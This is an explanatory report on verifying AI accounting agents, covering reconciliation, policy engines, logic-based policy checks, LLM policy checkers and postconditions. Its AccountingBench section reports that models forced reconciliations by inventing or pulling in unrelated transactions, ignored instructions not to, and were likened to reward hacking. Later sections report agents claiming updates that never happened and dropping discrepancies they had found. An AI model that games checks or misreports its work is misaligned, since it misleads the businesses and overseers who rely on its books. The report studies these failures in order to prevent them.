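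These figures assume that every invoice is a positive amount, that the cents follow no pattern, and that the totals are spread evenly over the range. The last assumption is wrong, because most combinations total near the middle of it. If the invoices are spread evenly between zero and $20,000, a payment near $150,000 has about 135 matching combinations, while a payment of a few hundred dollars may have none. With the limit of three, the chance of a false match is highest for payments near $30,000, at about one in 600, which is ten times the simple estimate but still low.

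Other conditions can remove the protection altogether. If every invoice is a multiple of $100, only 3,000 totals are possible, so the 4,525 combinations average 1.5 per total. Allowing a tolerance is almost as damaging. If the agent is allowed to be off by up to $1 in either direction, the one-in-600 chance rises to more than one in four.

The agent can also enlarge the pool by searching older months. With 60 open items instead of 30, there are 36,050 combinations of up to three items, nearly eight times as many.

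The best way to restrict which invoices could match a payment is to use information unrelated to the amount. If the bank line names a supplier with three open invoices, only seven combinations are possible, and an exact match among them is unlikely to be a coincidence. A list the company made before it paid, showing which invoices the payment covers, is better still because it leaves only one combination to test.

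### Forced matches in AccountingBench

Models have used this freedom to make accounts agree. In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test in which models closed the books of a real software company month by month and their results were compared with a certified public accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports the team's main finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month but later diverged by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

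The models had to pass a reconciliation check along the way. Members of Penrose's team explained in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced by frontpage, that the model had to identify the transactions that accounted for the difference between the ledger balance and the bank statement. The check therefore encouraged the kind of search described above, with the model itself choosing the transactions.

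A reader in that discussion quotes Penrose's write-up, which explains that models passed with incorrect books because they could invent transactions, or pull in unrelated ones, until the numbers added up. Another reader quotes an agent that was having trouble with plus and minus signs: "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

The team had anticipated this behaviour and told the models not to game the check. One member said the instruction reduced the problem at first, but the models eventually ignored it. Another said the errors looked more like reward hacking (satisfying a measure of success without doing the task) than pure hallucination. A company should not rely on a prompt to prevent forced matches. Instead, it can use a program that the model cannot change to apply the matching rules.

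The errors grew because each month started from the previous month's balances. In the team's example, a bank account's opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. Models could not explain such gaps, so they either did nothing or made a superficial first pass, which made the next month harder to close. A company can stop errors from carrying over by checking every opening balance against the previous bank statement and not starting the month until they agree.

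Claude and Grok kept trying until they found a way past the check, while some other models gave up. Giving up is the less harmful failure for a business, because a person then learns that the account does not reconcile.

AccountingBench is now mainly of historical interest. It covered one company and tested models that their developers have since replaced. Its chart showed the best of three runs for each experiment, so typical results may have been worse. Forced matches also predate AI. Bookkeepers use the term "plug" for an entry that exists only to make accounts agree, and one commenter described such entries as pervasive. The same check is therefore worth running on human work.

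### Citations and contradictions in FinBalance

FinBalance, the benchmark that Tumpati and colleagues published in June 2026, tests reconciliation under more controlled conditions. It contains 710 records, each a bundle of documents from an invented business. People wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules, and a program assembled the documents and calculated the correct entries. In 480 records the documents are consistent, and the model has to write journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet. The other 230 each contain a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose lines do not add up to its total. In those cases the model should name the contradiction and write no entries.

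GPT-5, the best of six models, produced an exactly correct balance sheet for 46% of the consistent records. For four of the other five models, the gap described earlier between the balance sheets they reported and those calculated from their entries was 26 to 41 percentage points.

The books can be wrong even when the gap is small. Grok-4.3's gap was 4 points, but it wrote only 40% as many entries as the documents required. Its balance sheets mostly agreed with its entries, but both left out the same transactions. Comparing a model's summary with its own ledger checks whether the two agree, but can't detect transactions missing from both.

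#### Right amount, wrong document

Tumpati and colleagues examined Gemini 3 Flash's citations in detail on a smaller set of 143 records. Of the entries with the correct accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. Ignoring citations, 57% of the entries were correct, but only 5% were fully correct once citations were counted.

Telling the model to cite more carefully reduced the mismatch by just 1.4 points, while giving it only the relevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. The model had trouble picking the right document from similar ones, and a firmer instruction does not make that easier.

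If a company uses the model's citations to trace entries, reviewers will often open a cited document, find that it does not support a correct entry, and waste time on a false alarm. If this happens for half of the entries, reviewers may stop opening the documents. It is safer for the matching program to find each document by its key and flag the entry for closer review when the model cited a different document.

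#### The cost of asking a model to make the figures agree

The team also tested whether models could fix their balance sheets. A program calculated the balance sheet from the model's entries, compared it with the one the model had reported, and returned the difference for each section. The model then had one chance to revise its answer, without being given correct figures or hints about individual entries.

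The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models the team tested this way. On 45 records where Gemini 3 Flash had the right entries but the wrong balance sheet, one revision fixed 84.4%, while selecting the best of three new attempts fixed 28.9%.

But the same feedback made models worse at reporting contradictions in the documents. The rate at which they named the right contradiction fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the last drop could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback steers models towards closing the difference instead of checking whether the documents can be reconciled at all. Similarly, in AccountingBench, models under pressure to make the balances agree stopped looking for the cause of the mismatch.

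A company can get most of the benefit without this drawback. It can check the documents for contradictions first, store any finding where the model cannot delete it, and have software calculate the balance sheet, so the model never needs to revise a total.

Software can also take over some of the contradiction checks. Overall, the six models correctly identified a bank statement whose closing balance conflicted with its transactions in 98% of attempts, but they identified an invoice that did not add up in only 60%. A program given the figures can check the addition on every invoice. The models did worst, at 23%, on claims for recoverable tax that the supplier's documents did not support. This check is harder to automate because someone has to decide what counts as support.

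The documents in FinBalance are clean text, without the bad scans, missing pages and handwriting that accounts departments deal with, so a finance team's own documents will probably cause more trouble.

### Reconciliation by newer models

More recent models still have difficulty with reconciliation, which accounts for 61 of the 160 tasks in the original APEX-Accounting set. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the July 2026 results, met 59.4% of the criteria on those tasks, its highest score among the four categories.

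Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how a model may identify a discrepancy early in its work and then omit or contradict it in the final entry. Benchek and colleagues found that models dropped or contradicted a correct intermediate result in 7 of the 74 low-scoring runs they classified. A company could easily overlook this failure because, unlike a forced match, it may leave no false transaction in the ledger. The company should therefore save each discrepancy outside the model's working notes as soon as the model reports it, and require an explanation for each before anyone closes the account.

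These results cannot show whether newer models still force matches over a full year. Each company in APEX-Accounting is frozen at a single month-end, so a model never has to work from balances it got wrong the month before. Until a newer test covers a full year, a company has reason not to let the model close differences itself. The model can suggest which invoices explain a payment, and a program can check the suggestion against references, amounts and dates. If the suggestion fails, the item should stay open until a person finds the evidence, even if the month closes with an unexplained $900 difference.

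## Checking actions and answers against written policy

Reconciliation can show that a payment matches an order and a delivery, but not that the company's rules allowed it. Checking that requires applying the written policy to the facts of each case. Software can do this reliably when a rule depends on a few clear facts, such as an amount and an approval. Policies written in ordinary prose are harder to apply, and companies increasingly use language models to translate them into rules software can run or to apply them directly.

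### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine applies its rules before the action takes place. It usually returns "allow" or "deny", and the payment software goes ahead only if the answer is "allow".

Suppose the invented company, which already requires a manager's approval for invoices above $4,000, also requires the finance director's approval for invoices above $10,000. In Rego, the language of a free policy engine called OPA, the director's limit looks like this:

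```
package director_limit

default allow := false

allow if input.amount <= 10000

allow if input.director_approved == true
```

The policy refuses a payment by default and allows it only if the amount is $10,000 or less or the finance director has approved it. `input` stands for the facts that other software sends to the engine. The manager's limit is a separate policy, and a payment must pass both.

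Open Policy Agent's manual, *Policy Language*, explains how the engine combines rules. Every condition in a rule must be true, but rules with the same name are alternatives, so a payment needs to satisfy only one. An $8,000 payment satisfies the rule about the amount, so the engine allows it. A $14,000 payment without the director's approval satisfies neither rule, so the engine refuses it by default.

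The default also matters when a fact is missing. If the payment software sends no amount, the comparison with $10,000 evaluates to "undefined" rather than true or false. The rule then does not apply, and the engine refuses the payment unless the director has approved it.

Some companies instead write policies that allow everything no rule forbids. *How to Write Your First Rules in Rego*, a tutorial from Styra, the company that created OPA, ends with such a policy. One rule denies requests from users who are not administrators and puts the user's name in the denial message. Under the behaviour the manual describes, a missing name leaves the message undefined, so the rule produces no denial and the request could get through. A company that pays invoices should refuse by default, so that a missing fact delays a payment instead of releasing it.

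Because the engine always gives the same answer for the same facts, an auditor can rerun any past decision. The company only has to keep the facts and the version of the policy that applied at the time.

### Splitting an invoice to stay under the limit

A $14,000 invoice needs the director's approval. If the supplier, an employee or the AI workflow splits it into two invoices of $7,000, the engine allows both without the director's approval. A manager still has to approve each one, but may see them on different days. The engine has applied the rule correctly, but the rule limits single invoices, and the company meant to limit how much it spends on one purchase without asking the director.

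To repair the rule, the company can add up everything the supplier has billed on the same order. These lines replace the rule about the amount:

```
earlier := [inv.amount |
    some inv in data.invoices
    inv.order == input.order
]

allow if sum(earlier) + input.amount <= 10000
```

In plain words, the rule adds the new invoice to all earlier invoices for the same order and allows the payment if the total is $10,000 or less. The first $7,000 invoice passes. The second brings the total to $14,000, so it goes to the director.

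The repair is easy to get wrong. In Rego, square brackets make a list, which keeps duplicate values, while curly brackets make a set, which keeps each value only once. Suppose the programmer types curly brackets and a supplier splits a $16,000 bill into four $4,000 invoices. The set of earlier amounts holds at most one 4,000, so the engine calculates a total of $4,000 for the first invoice and $8,000 for each of the others, and allows all four. No manager sees them either, because none is above $4,000. A test with two $7,000 invoices would not reveal the mistake, because there is only one earlier amount to add.

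The rule also fails when the order number is missing. A missing number matches no earlier invoices, so their sum is zero and each $7,000 invoice passes, even though the policy refuses by default. The rule therefore also needs to require that the order exists in the purchasing system. Another failure occurs if the engine checks both invoices before the company has listed either as accepted, because it calculates a total of $7,000 each time.

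Someone can also split the order itself. Adding up a supplier's invoices for the month would catch this but would also flag ordinary business. The packaging supplier, which bills $4,800 per delivery, would exceed the limit with its third delivery of the month. A company might reasonably block payments based on the order total and use the supplier total only to choose cases for review.

### A correct decision on a false fact

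Suppose the $14,000 invoice arrives whole, but the model misreads it as $1,400 and sends that figure to the engine. The engine correctly allows a payment of $1,400. The figure is also below the manager's limit, so nobody looks at the invoice. The log shows $1,400 and a valid decision, and an auditor who reruns the decision will get the same answer.

The damage depends on how much the company pays. If it pays $1,400, it still owes $12,600, and the supplier will probably complain. When the workflow tries to pay the rest, the total for the order reaches $14,000 and the repaired rule sends the payment to the director. But if the payment software takes the amount directly from the supplier's electronic invoice, the company pays $14,000 without any approval.

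To prevent this, the payment software, rather than the model, should send the engine the amount it is about to pay. The approval should likewise come from the approval system's log and count only for the invoice and amount that the director saw. These measures ensure that the engine checks the real payment, but confirming that the company owes that amount still requires comparing it with the order and the warehouse's count.

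More sophisticated engines have the same weakness. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a mathematically proved procedure for deciding whether an AI agent may use a tool. The proof guarantees only that decisions follow the formal version of the policy, given the trusted inputs, so a false amount in a trusted field would still produce a wrong decision.

### Translating prose into logic

A company may use a chatbot to explain policies with pages of conditions and exceptions, such as an expenses handbook or an airline's refund terms. According to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), the dominant approach is to put the policy text in the chatbot's prompt. The chatbot must then both interpret and apply the rules. Alternatively, a model can translate the policy and the chatbot's answer into logical formulas. A solver, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together,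 then determines whether the answer follows from the policy.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The customer uploads a policy document, and a language model goes through it passage by passage. The model defines variables, such as the amount of an invoice, and writes rules that connect them. Software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and checks for contradictions. The customer's experts can review the rules in structured English and write test questions with the verdicts they expect.

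When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises (the facts it states) and a conclusion. Three models do this separately, and by default their translations must agree in meaning. The solver then compares the result with the rules. The service has seven possible verdicts, illustrated here with the invented company's approval limits:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example of an answer |
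|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and the stated facts. | "The invoice is for $14,000, so it needs the director's approval." |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts them. | "The invoice is for $14,000, so it doesn't need the director's approval." |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false. | "This invoice needs the director's approval." (The amount is not given.) |
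| Impossible | The stated facts contradict the rules. | "This $14,000 invoice doesn't need the director's approval, so you can pay it today." |
| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations disagree. | "The invoice is over the limit." (This could mean $4,000 or $10,000.) |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the statement. | "The supplier usually replies quickly." |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long. | An answer the length of a handbook |

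A solver can find combinations that a reader would overlook. In an example from An and colleagues, a park charges seniors $35.75 in the low season, after a discount, a fee and tax. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough. But visitors who accept a smaller discount can buy credits for $0.60 each and spend them as $1. With 15 credits, the visit costs $35.34. The solver found this counterexample and returned "satisfiable". Two Claude models, now well out of date, had accepted the chatbot's answer as valid.

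### Where language models re-enter the check

The solver applies the rules reliably, but language models write both the rules and the claims it compares. *FOL-Proof* (2026) points out that translation into logic moves the risk of faulty reasoning to the translation step rather than removing it. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that fail to run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. The second kind is more dangerous because the software reports no error. Requiring three models to agree catches some of these mistakes, but not those that all three make.

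An and colleagues found such an error when they translated an airline's refund policy. The document begins with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. It lists exceptions later, including for passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The automatic translation did not connect the two passages, so under its rules these passengers were both entitled and not entitled to a refund. When a chatbot correctly told one of them that a refund was due, the service returned "impossible". A reviewer could at least see this contradiction and trace it to two rules. If the translation had left out the exceptions, the service would have rejected correct answers without any sign that the rules were wrong.

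A language model can also help correct the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that identifies the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's own tests. This saves work, but the revised rules may still misstate the document in cases the tests don't cover. The customer should hold back some tests and run them on the revised policy.

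The solver also does not check whether the premises are true. AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, warns that a student's claim to an extension based on a fake doctor's note might be found valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Similarly, "the director approved this $14,000 invoice, so you can pay it" is valid whether or not she approved it.

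This matters when a company uses the verdicts to improve answers automatically. An and colleagues took policies from six businesses and had a model revise rejected answers using the service's feedback. After three rounds, the share of valid answers had risen from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from answers that lacked a condition. A model can properly repair such an answer by stating the condition ("you can pay this if the director approves it"), but the solver would also accept an answer that claimed the condition was already met.

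Even an answer that follows from true premises can mislead. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that people routinely infer things from a statement that don't logically follow from it. Suppose a chatbot says that some invoices above $10,000 need the director's approval. This is logically consistent with a policy that all such invoices need approval, but an employee would conclude that some don't. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for such misunderstandings, since the models' inferences tend to match people's.

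AWS's service reports its findings but does not block anything, so the customer's own software has to decide what happens after each verdict.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". Neither AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), where the phrase appears, nor the longer AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) defines the measure. The closest figure in the researchers' paper is a "soundness" of 99.4%, from 1,689 decisions on answers about policy documents:

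| | Answer was valid | Answer was not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Service approved it | 169 | 10 |
| Service did not approve it | 962 | 548 |

An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals:

1 − 10 ÷ 1,689 = 99.4%

A check that approves nothing scores 100% on this measure. AWS's service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers (169 of 1,131), and its ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was about 42%. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. A customer who reads "99%" as the chance that an approved answer is correct would expect far fewer wrong approvals than the test found.

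The researchers acknowledge that a checker can score higher on soundness by withholding approval, and they report the other figures alongside soundness. They chose this measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to be wrongly approved. When the service withholds approval, the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person.

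That trade-off would be expensive for an accounts department. At the same rates, a check on the invented company's 10,000 invoices would approve about 1,434 of the 9,600 correct ones and 7 of the 400 wrong ones. Staff would have to deal with the other 8,559.

An and colleagues also tested a language model that judged the answers directly. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 55% of the valid answers. On this test, it differed from AWS's service mainly in approving nearly four times as many answers. It made 49 wrong approvals, nearly five times as many as the service. That was 7.3% of its approvals, compared with 5.6% for the service, a difference that could be due to chance.

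The test may understate what the service can do, because nobody had corrected the automatically translated rules. After people spent several hours correcting the rules for the airline's refund policy, the service approved 45.5% of valid answers, up from 25%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. That comparison used only 62 test cases, and the people correcting the rules had already run about two-thirds of them.

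The main test's results may also overstate how well the service works. The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, by removing conditions or reversing conclusions, and they caution that chatbots may make different mistakes. Most of the researchers work for AWS, and their test set is not public. No independent test of the service appears to have been published.

### Language models as policy checkers

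A policy engine that receives only the details of a proposed action cannot apply rules that depend on what people have said to each other. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) counted 43 requirements in a simulated airline's policy. For 29 of them, a checker needs the conversation or the result of an earlier look-up. For example, the agent may book a flight only after the customer has seen the details and agreed.

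The booking instruction looks the same whether or not the customer agreed. If a tenth of such instructions lack consent, a checker that sees only the instruction must either allow them all, including that tenth, or block them all. Kang and colleagues express the cost of the missing history mathematically. Let *p* be the probability that an instruction complies, given the history, and let *A* be the instruction itself. The best possible checker that sees only *A* has an expected squared error that exceeds that of a checker with the full history by:

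E[Var(*p* | *A*)]

In the example, *p* is 1 for nine-tenths of the instructions and 0 for the rest, so the extra error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. More information can reduce this error, but more computing power cannot. A company that records approvals in a system gives its policy engine the information it needs. When consent exists only in a chat or an email, a person or program has to read the messages to find it.

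#### PolicyGuard

PolicyGuard (Kang et al., June 2026) places a second language model between an AI agent and the company's systems. Each time the agent tries to change a record, this model reads the conversation, the full policy and a checklist for that type of change, which another language model has written in advance. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the change or blocks it and sends the agent feedback on what is missing.

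On 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks, PolicyGuard raised the pass rate from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A task counted as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. In each case, the same model served as both agent and checker. Statistical tests that pooled the three models supported the overall gain, but some results for individual models could be due to chance.

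The gain came mainly from refusals. In 24 of the tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and with PolicyGuard all three agents passed every one. GPT 5.4 did not improve on the 26 tasks it was supposed to carry out. It completed only five of them in all four attempts, with or without PolicyGuard.

A separate check raised GPT 5.4's pass rate by 12 points, compared with 4 points when the model reviewed its own proposed changes using the same policy and checklist.

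The published counts give only an upper limit on PolicyGuard's false-alarm rate. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard blocked 44.1% of 247 attempted changes. By subtraction, about 95 of those blocks were among the 233 attempts in tasks that the agent was supposed to carry out. Kang and colleagues warn that not every such attempt was proper, since the agent may not yet have asked for the customer's consent. The false-alarm rate on these attempts was therefore at most 41% and probably lower. The blocks also lengthened these conversations from about 19 turns to 23.

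The PolicyGuard team compared the model-written airline checklists with the policy by hand and found that one of the 43 requirements was missing and eight were only partly covered. One checklist gave certain passengers three free bags instead of four. A language model had already reviewed the checklists without catching these errors. PolicyGuard also reads the original policy, which limits the harm, but the team does not claim that it always follows the policy when the policy and a checklist conflict.

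PolicyGuard does not check what the agent promises in conversation, so an agent could offer a refund that the policy forbids. It can also treat false claims as true. When simulated customers said that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard passed 21 of the 24 refusal tasks, down from all 24. The same error could occur if an email to the invented company falsely claimed that the director had approved an invoice. A policy engine that reads the approval log would not be affected by the email.

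#### PolicyGuide

PolicyGuard acts only when the agent tries to change something, which may be too late if the agent has already skipped a step. In August 2026, the same team published *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which describes a checker that follows the whole procedure. A language model turns the policy into a flowchart in advance. Before each of the agent's replies, the checker finds the current position on the chart and tells the agent to do the first incomplete step. Ordinary code stores the position, so the checker does not have to remember it.

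With GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker, the shares of tasks passed in all four attempts were:

| Simulated business | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide's large advantage in telecom fits its design, because the telecom policy has long sequences of diagnosis and repair in which order matters. The differences in retail could be due to chance. PolicyGuide passed 22 of the 24 airline refusal tasks, slightly fewer than PolicyGuard.

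The team also checked whether agents in 160 telecom runs had both followed the procedure and reached the right outcome. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of runs did both, compared with 13.1% for PolicyGuard and 17.5% without a checker. Even with PolicyGuide, more than a third of the runs with the right outcome had broken the procedure somewhere. A company that has to show regulators it followed certain steps would need to check those steps separately from the outcome.

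The paper's main results do not include a false-alarm rate for PolicyGuide. A review of 18 failed telecom runs attributed ten to the checker telling the agent to hand the customer to a person too early, which is a kind of false alarm.

PolicyGuide is less strict than its results might suggest. It stops the first unauthorised change after each customer message but lets further attempts through until the next message, so an agent that ignores the warning and immediately tries again will succeed. If the checker fails, the agent continues without it. Kang and colleagues describe PolicyGuide as an aid that should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

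All these tests used simulated customers and agents that newer models have since surpassed. For payments, it is sensible to have a policy engine enforce the approval limits and a language model check only what depends on the conversation. A payment should go out only if both allow it, so that the model can stop a payment but never override the limits.

### What a pass shows

With any checker, a pass means that the policy permitted the action on the stated facts. The company may still not have wanted the action. If the workflow orders another 400 cartons when the warehouse already holds a year's supply, the $4,800 order breaks no approval limit once a manager has signed it. To catch this, someone has to write down the order's purpose, such as keeping stock above a certain level, and separately check whether the order is needed for that purpose. A permitted action may also fail to have the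 right effect, which only the records in the affected systems can show.

A pass also doesn't show that the policy is right. The rule for the director's limit compares the invoice amount with 10,000 but ignores the currency, so an invoice for €9,500 passes even though it is worth $10,450 at $1.10 to the euro. The repaired rule has another gap. If the supplier has issued a $5,000 credit note on the order and the company records it as a negative invoice, a new $14,000 invoice brings the total to only $9,000 and passes.

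In other cases, the written policy itself is unclear. The airline's document offers a possible refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late, but does not make clear whether passengers who took the flight anyway can claim it. An and colleagues concluded that a person has to resolve such ambiguities. If a model resolves them while translating the document, the solver will apply the model's guess as consistently as any other rule.

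Before relying on a rule, the company can run it on the past year's payments and ask the policy's owner to review every case where the engine and the staff disagreed. Some of these will be mistakes by staff, and others will be gaps in the rule. Past payments cover only situations that have come up, so the owner should add invented cases, such as the split invoice, the missing order number, the invoice in euros, and payments of exactly $10,000 and $10,000.01.

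## Confirming what an agent changed in operational systems

A policy check takes place before the action, so a checker has to read the affected records afterwards to find out what the action did. Neither the agent's closing report nor the success message that the accounting software returns to the agent can replace this step. The report is often wrong when the work has failed. The success message looks more trustworthy because the model didn't write it, but it covers only the request that the software received. That request may have been wrong, and it may have caused other changes not covered by the message.

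### How records end up wrong after a reported success

The records can differ from the message in several ways:

- Nothing changes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe a run in which a bank employee with read-only access to an internal program asked for permission to edit. The access software returned an error because he already had some access. The agent told him it had updated his access.
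- Only part of the change happens. The workflow records a $4,200 debt but fails to link it to the purchase order. The ledger is right, but the running total for the order is $4,200 too low, so a later duplicate invoice may pass.
- Something extra changes. Many databases contain triggers, small programs that run automatically when a record changes. The agent marks an invoice as paid, and a trigger adds a notification that nobody approved.
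- The change appears late. Large systems often keep several copies of their data, and some copies take time to catch up. A checker that reads an old copy finds no entry, although the entry exists.
- A retry repeats the change. This can happen when the connection drops before the confirmation comes back.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines a tool as atomic if the response an agent receives always accurately describes how its action changed the state of the system. Most agent software assumes that tools are atomic, but many business systems are not.

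### Weak and full postconditions

A postcondition tests the records instead of relying on the response. Mansoor and colleagues write it as a function C(S′), which is 1 if S′ contains every expected effect of the action and 0 otherwise. A weak postcondition for posting an invoice would be:

C(S′) = [the row exists]

This passes even if the software created the row and then failed before filling in the amount. The full version, where ∧ means "and", is:

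C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number matches the request] ∧ [its amount matches the request]

A weak check can also miss a wrong value. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on older Windows software, including a program for dental practices. One agent added a new patient and reported success. The patient's row existed and looked plausible, but the insurance number was 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

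Even the full version would accept two identical rows for the same invoice, so the company should also require that exactly one row has that supplier and invoice number.

The check also misses errors in the agent's own request, because it takes the expected values from that request. If the model misreads a $4,800 invoice as $8,400 and posts that amount, the row matches the request and the postcondition passes. The checker therefore has to take the expected amount from the controller's claim.

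Software can't derive a postcondition from the request alone, so someone who knows the business has to write one for each type of action. The checker should only read records, so that checks can be repeated safely. Besides "pass" and "fail", it needs to be able to return "unknown" when the records may be out of date.

### Checking before a retry

Suppose 200 of the month's 10,000 posting requests time out, but the software has already posted the invoices for 150 of them. If the agent retries all 200, it creates 150 duplicates, and if it retries none, 50 invoices stay out of the ledger. The agent can avoid both errors by looking for each entry first and retrying only if it is missing, as long as it reads current data. If it reads an old copy of the ledger that lacks 15 of the 150 posted invoices, it creates 15 duplicates.

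An idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action, can prevent these remaining duplicates. Software that supports such keys ignores a second request with the same key. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. For invoices, it would be safer to use the supplier and invoice number. If a different agent retried the request, or the retry fell in the next time period, their key would change and the duplicate would get through.

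The researchers tested their method in a simulator with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, delayed data, partial changes and conflicts with other users' edits. At the highest fault level, for example, the chance of a timeout after the request had gone out was 35%. Each figure below is the share of 25 runs in which the agent repeated an action that should have happened once:

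| Task and method | Low faults | Medium faults | High faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, immediate retry | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| Customer, check first | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Invoice, immediate retry | 32% | 52% | 76% |
| Invoice, check first | 0% | 16% | 20% |

All six comparisons by Mansoor and colleagues favour checking first. They describe the reduction as significant in every setting, but their p-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels (0.0502 and 0.0622) are just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

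With immediate retries and high faults, 96% of the invoice runs counted as successful and 76% contained a duplicate action. At least 72% of the runs therefore counted as successful despite containing a duplicate, so a company that measured only task success would have missed most of the duplicates.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit for an ordinary agent, because the researchers told the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. In a separate run of the customer task, they also tested an agent that checked after an unclear failure but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and duplicated an action in 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for the agent that could retry after checking. The difference is too small to show that retrying does harm, but most of the benefit seems to come from the check. For payments, a company can reasonably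 have the agent check once and pass anything unresolved to a person.

### Approved and observed changes

A postcondition checks for expected effects, so it can pass even when the action also changed something else. Finding unwanted side effects requires comparing the records before and after the action, or having a log of every change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, software that compares all the changes an action made with the changes someone approved.

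In their example, a company approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends the correct command, but a database trigger also writes a notification. The approved outcome, A, is the complete list of changes that the approver accepts. The observed outcome, E, is the list of changes that the action made:

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification about invoice 4711}

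Both lists keep repeated items, so two notifications are different from one. EffectMatch then returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The record of changes is complete, and E = A. | Only the invoice's status changed. |
| Diverged | The record of changes is complete, and E ≠ A. | The trigger also wrote a notification. |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that the record of changes is complete. | A payment service accepted a request, but its response never arrived. |

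In the example, EffectMatch runs the command inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. It logs every write to the tables it watches, including writes by triggers. The command returns the invoice as paid, but the log also shows the notification. EffectMatch cancels both changes, so the invoice stays pending. It also saves the rejection, which stops later steps, such as reconciliation, from treating the invoice as paid.

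If the notification is harmless, the approver can add it to the approved changes. Business software makes many entries automatically, so a company that introduces this kind of check should expect false alarms until it has listed which automatic entries it accepts.

An approval also works only once, and only in the circumstances in which it was given. If the company blocks the supplier after approving the payment, EffectMatch rejects the approval.

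#### Why the agent can supply neither list

If A comes from the agent's request, it repeats any mistake in that request. The misread $8,400 invoice would then get the verdict "exact".

If instead the controller supplies A but the agent reports E, E can match A even when the records don't. The agent may not know about the notification, because the database's response didn't mention it. The agent may also report a change it only intended to make.

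Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the work. The person or application responsible for the task supplies A before the action, using the original request, the existing records and the business rules. The database's own logs supply E. Separate software compares the two and saves the result.

The source of an approval matters even when the approved changes match the actual ones. In 20 test runs, the researchers replaced the approval with one from an untrusted source that described the same changes. A checker that could see every change but did not check the source accepted all 20, while EffectMatch rejected them.

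### What the EffectMatch tests show

Zhang and colleagues wrote approved outcomes by hand for 12 tasks in online shopping, customer support and travel. In one task, a customer wants to cancel whatever the shop can still cancel in an order. The phone has arrived but its case has not shipped, so the approved outcome cancels only the case and refunds 35. When the researchers changed the refund to 36 in one test, EffectMatch rejected it.

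Researchers testing EffectMatch also made the workflow skip a change, repeat one, or alter an unrelated field. These faults produced wrong records in 39 combinations of task and fault, each run three times. EffectMatch rejected all 117 of these runs and accepted all 36 runs without a fault. A simpler method, which rejected a run only when a tool returned an error, accepted all 117. The repeated runs followed fixed scripts, so the evidence amounts to 39 cases rather than 117.

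The faults also included 27 runs in which a repeated request did not change the final records. EffectMatch accepted these, which is correct if only the final state matters. A company that needs to catch repeated messages has to compare each write instead of the net change.

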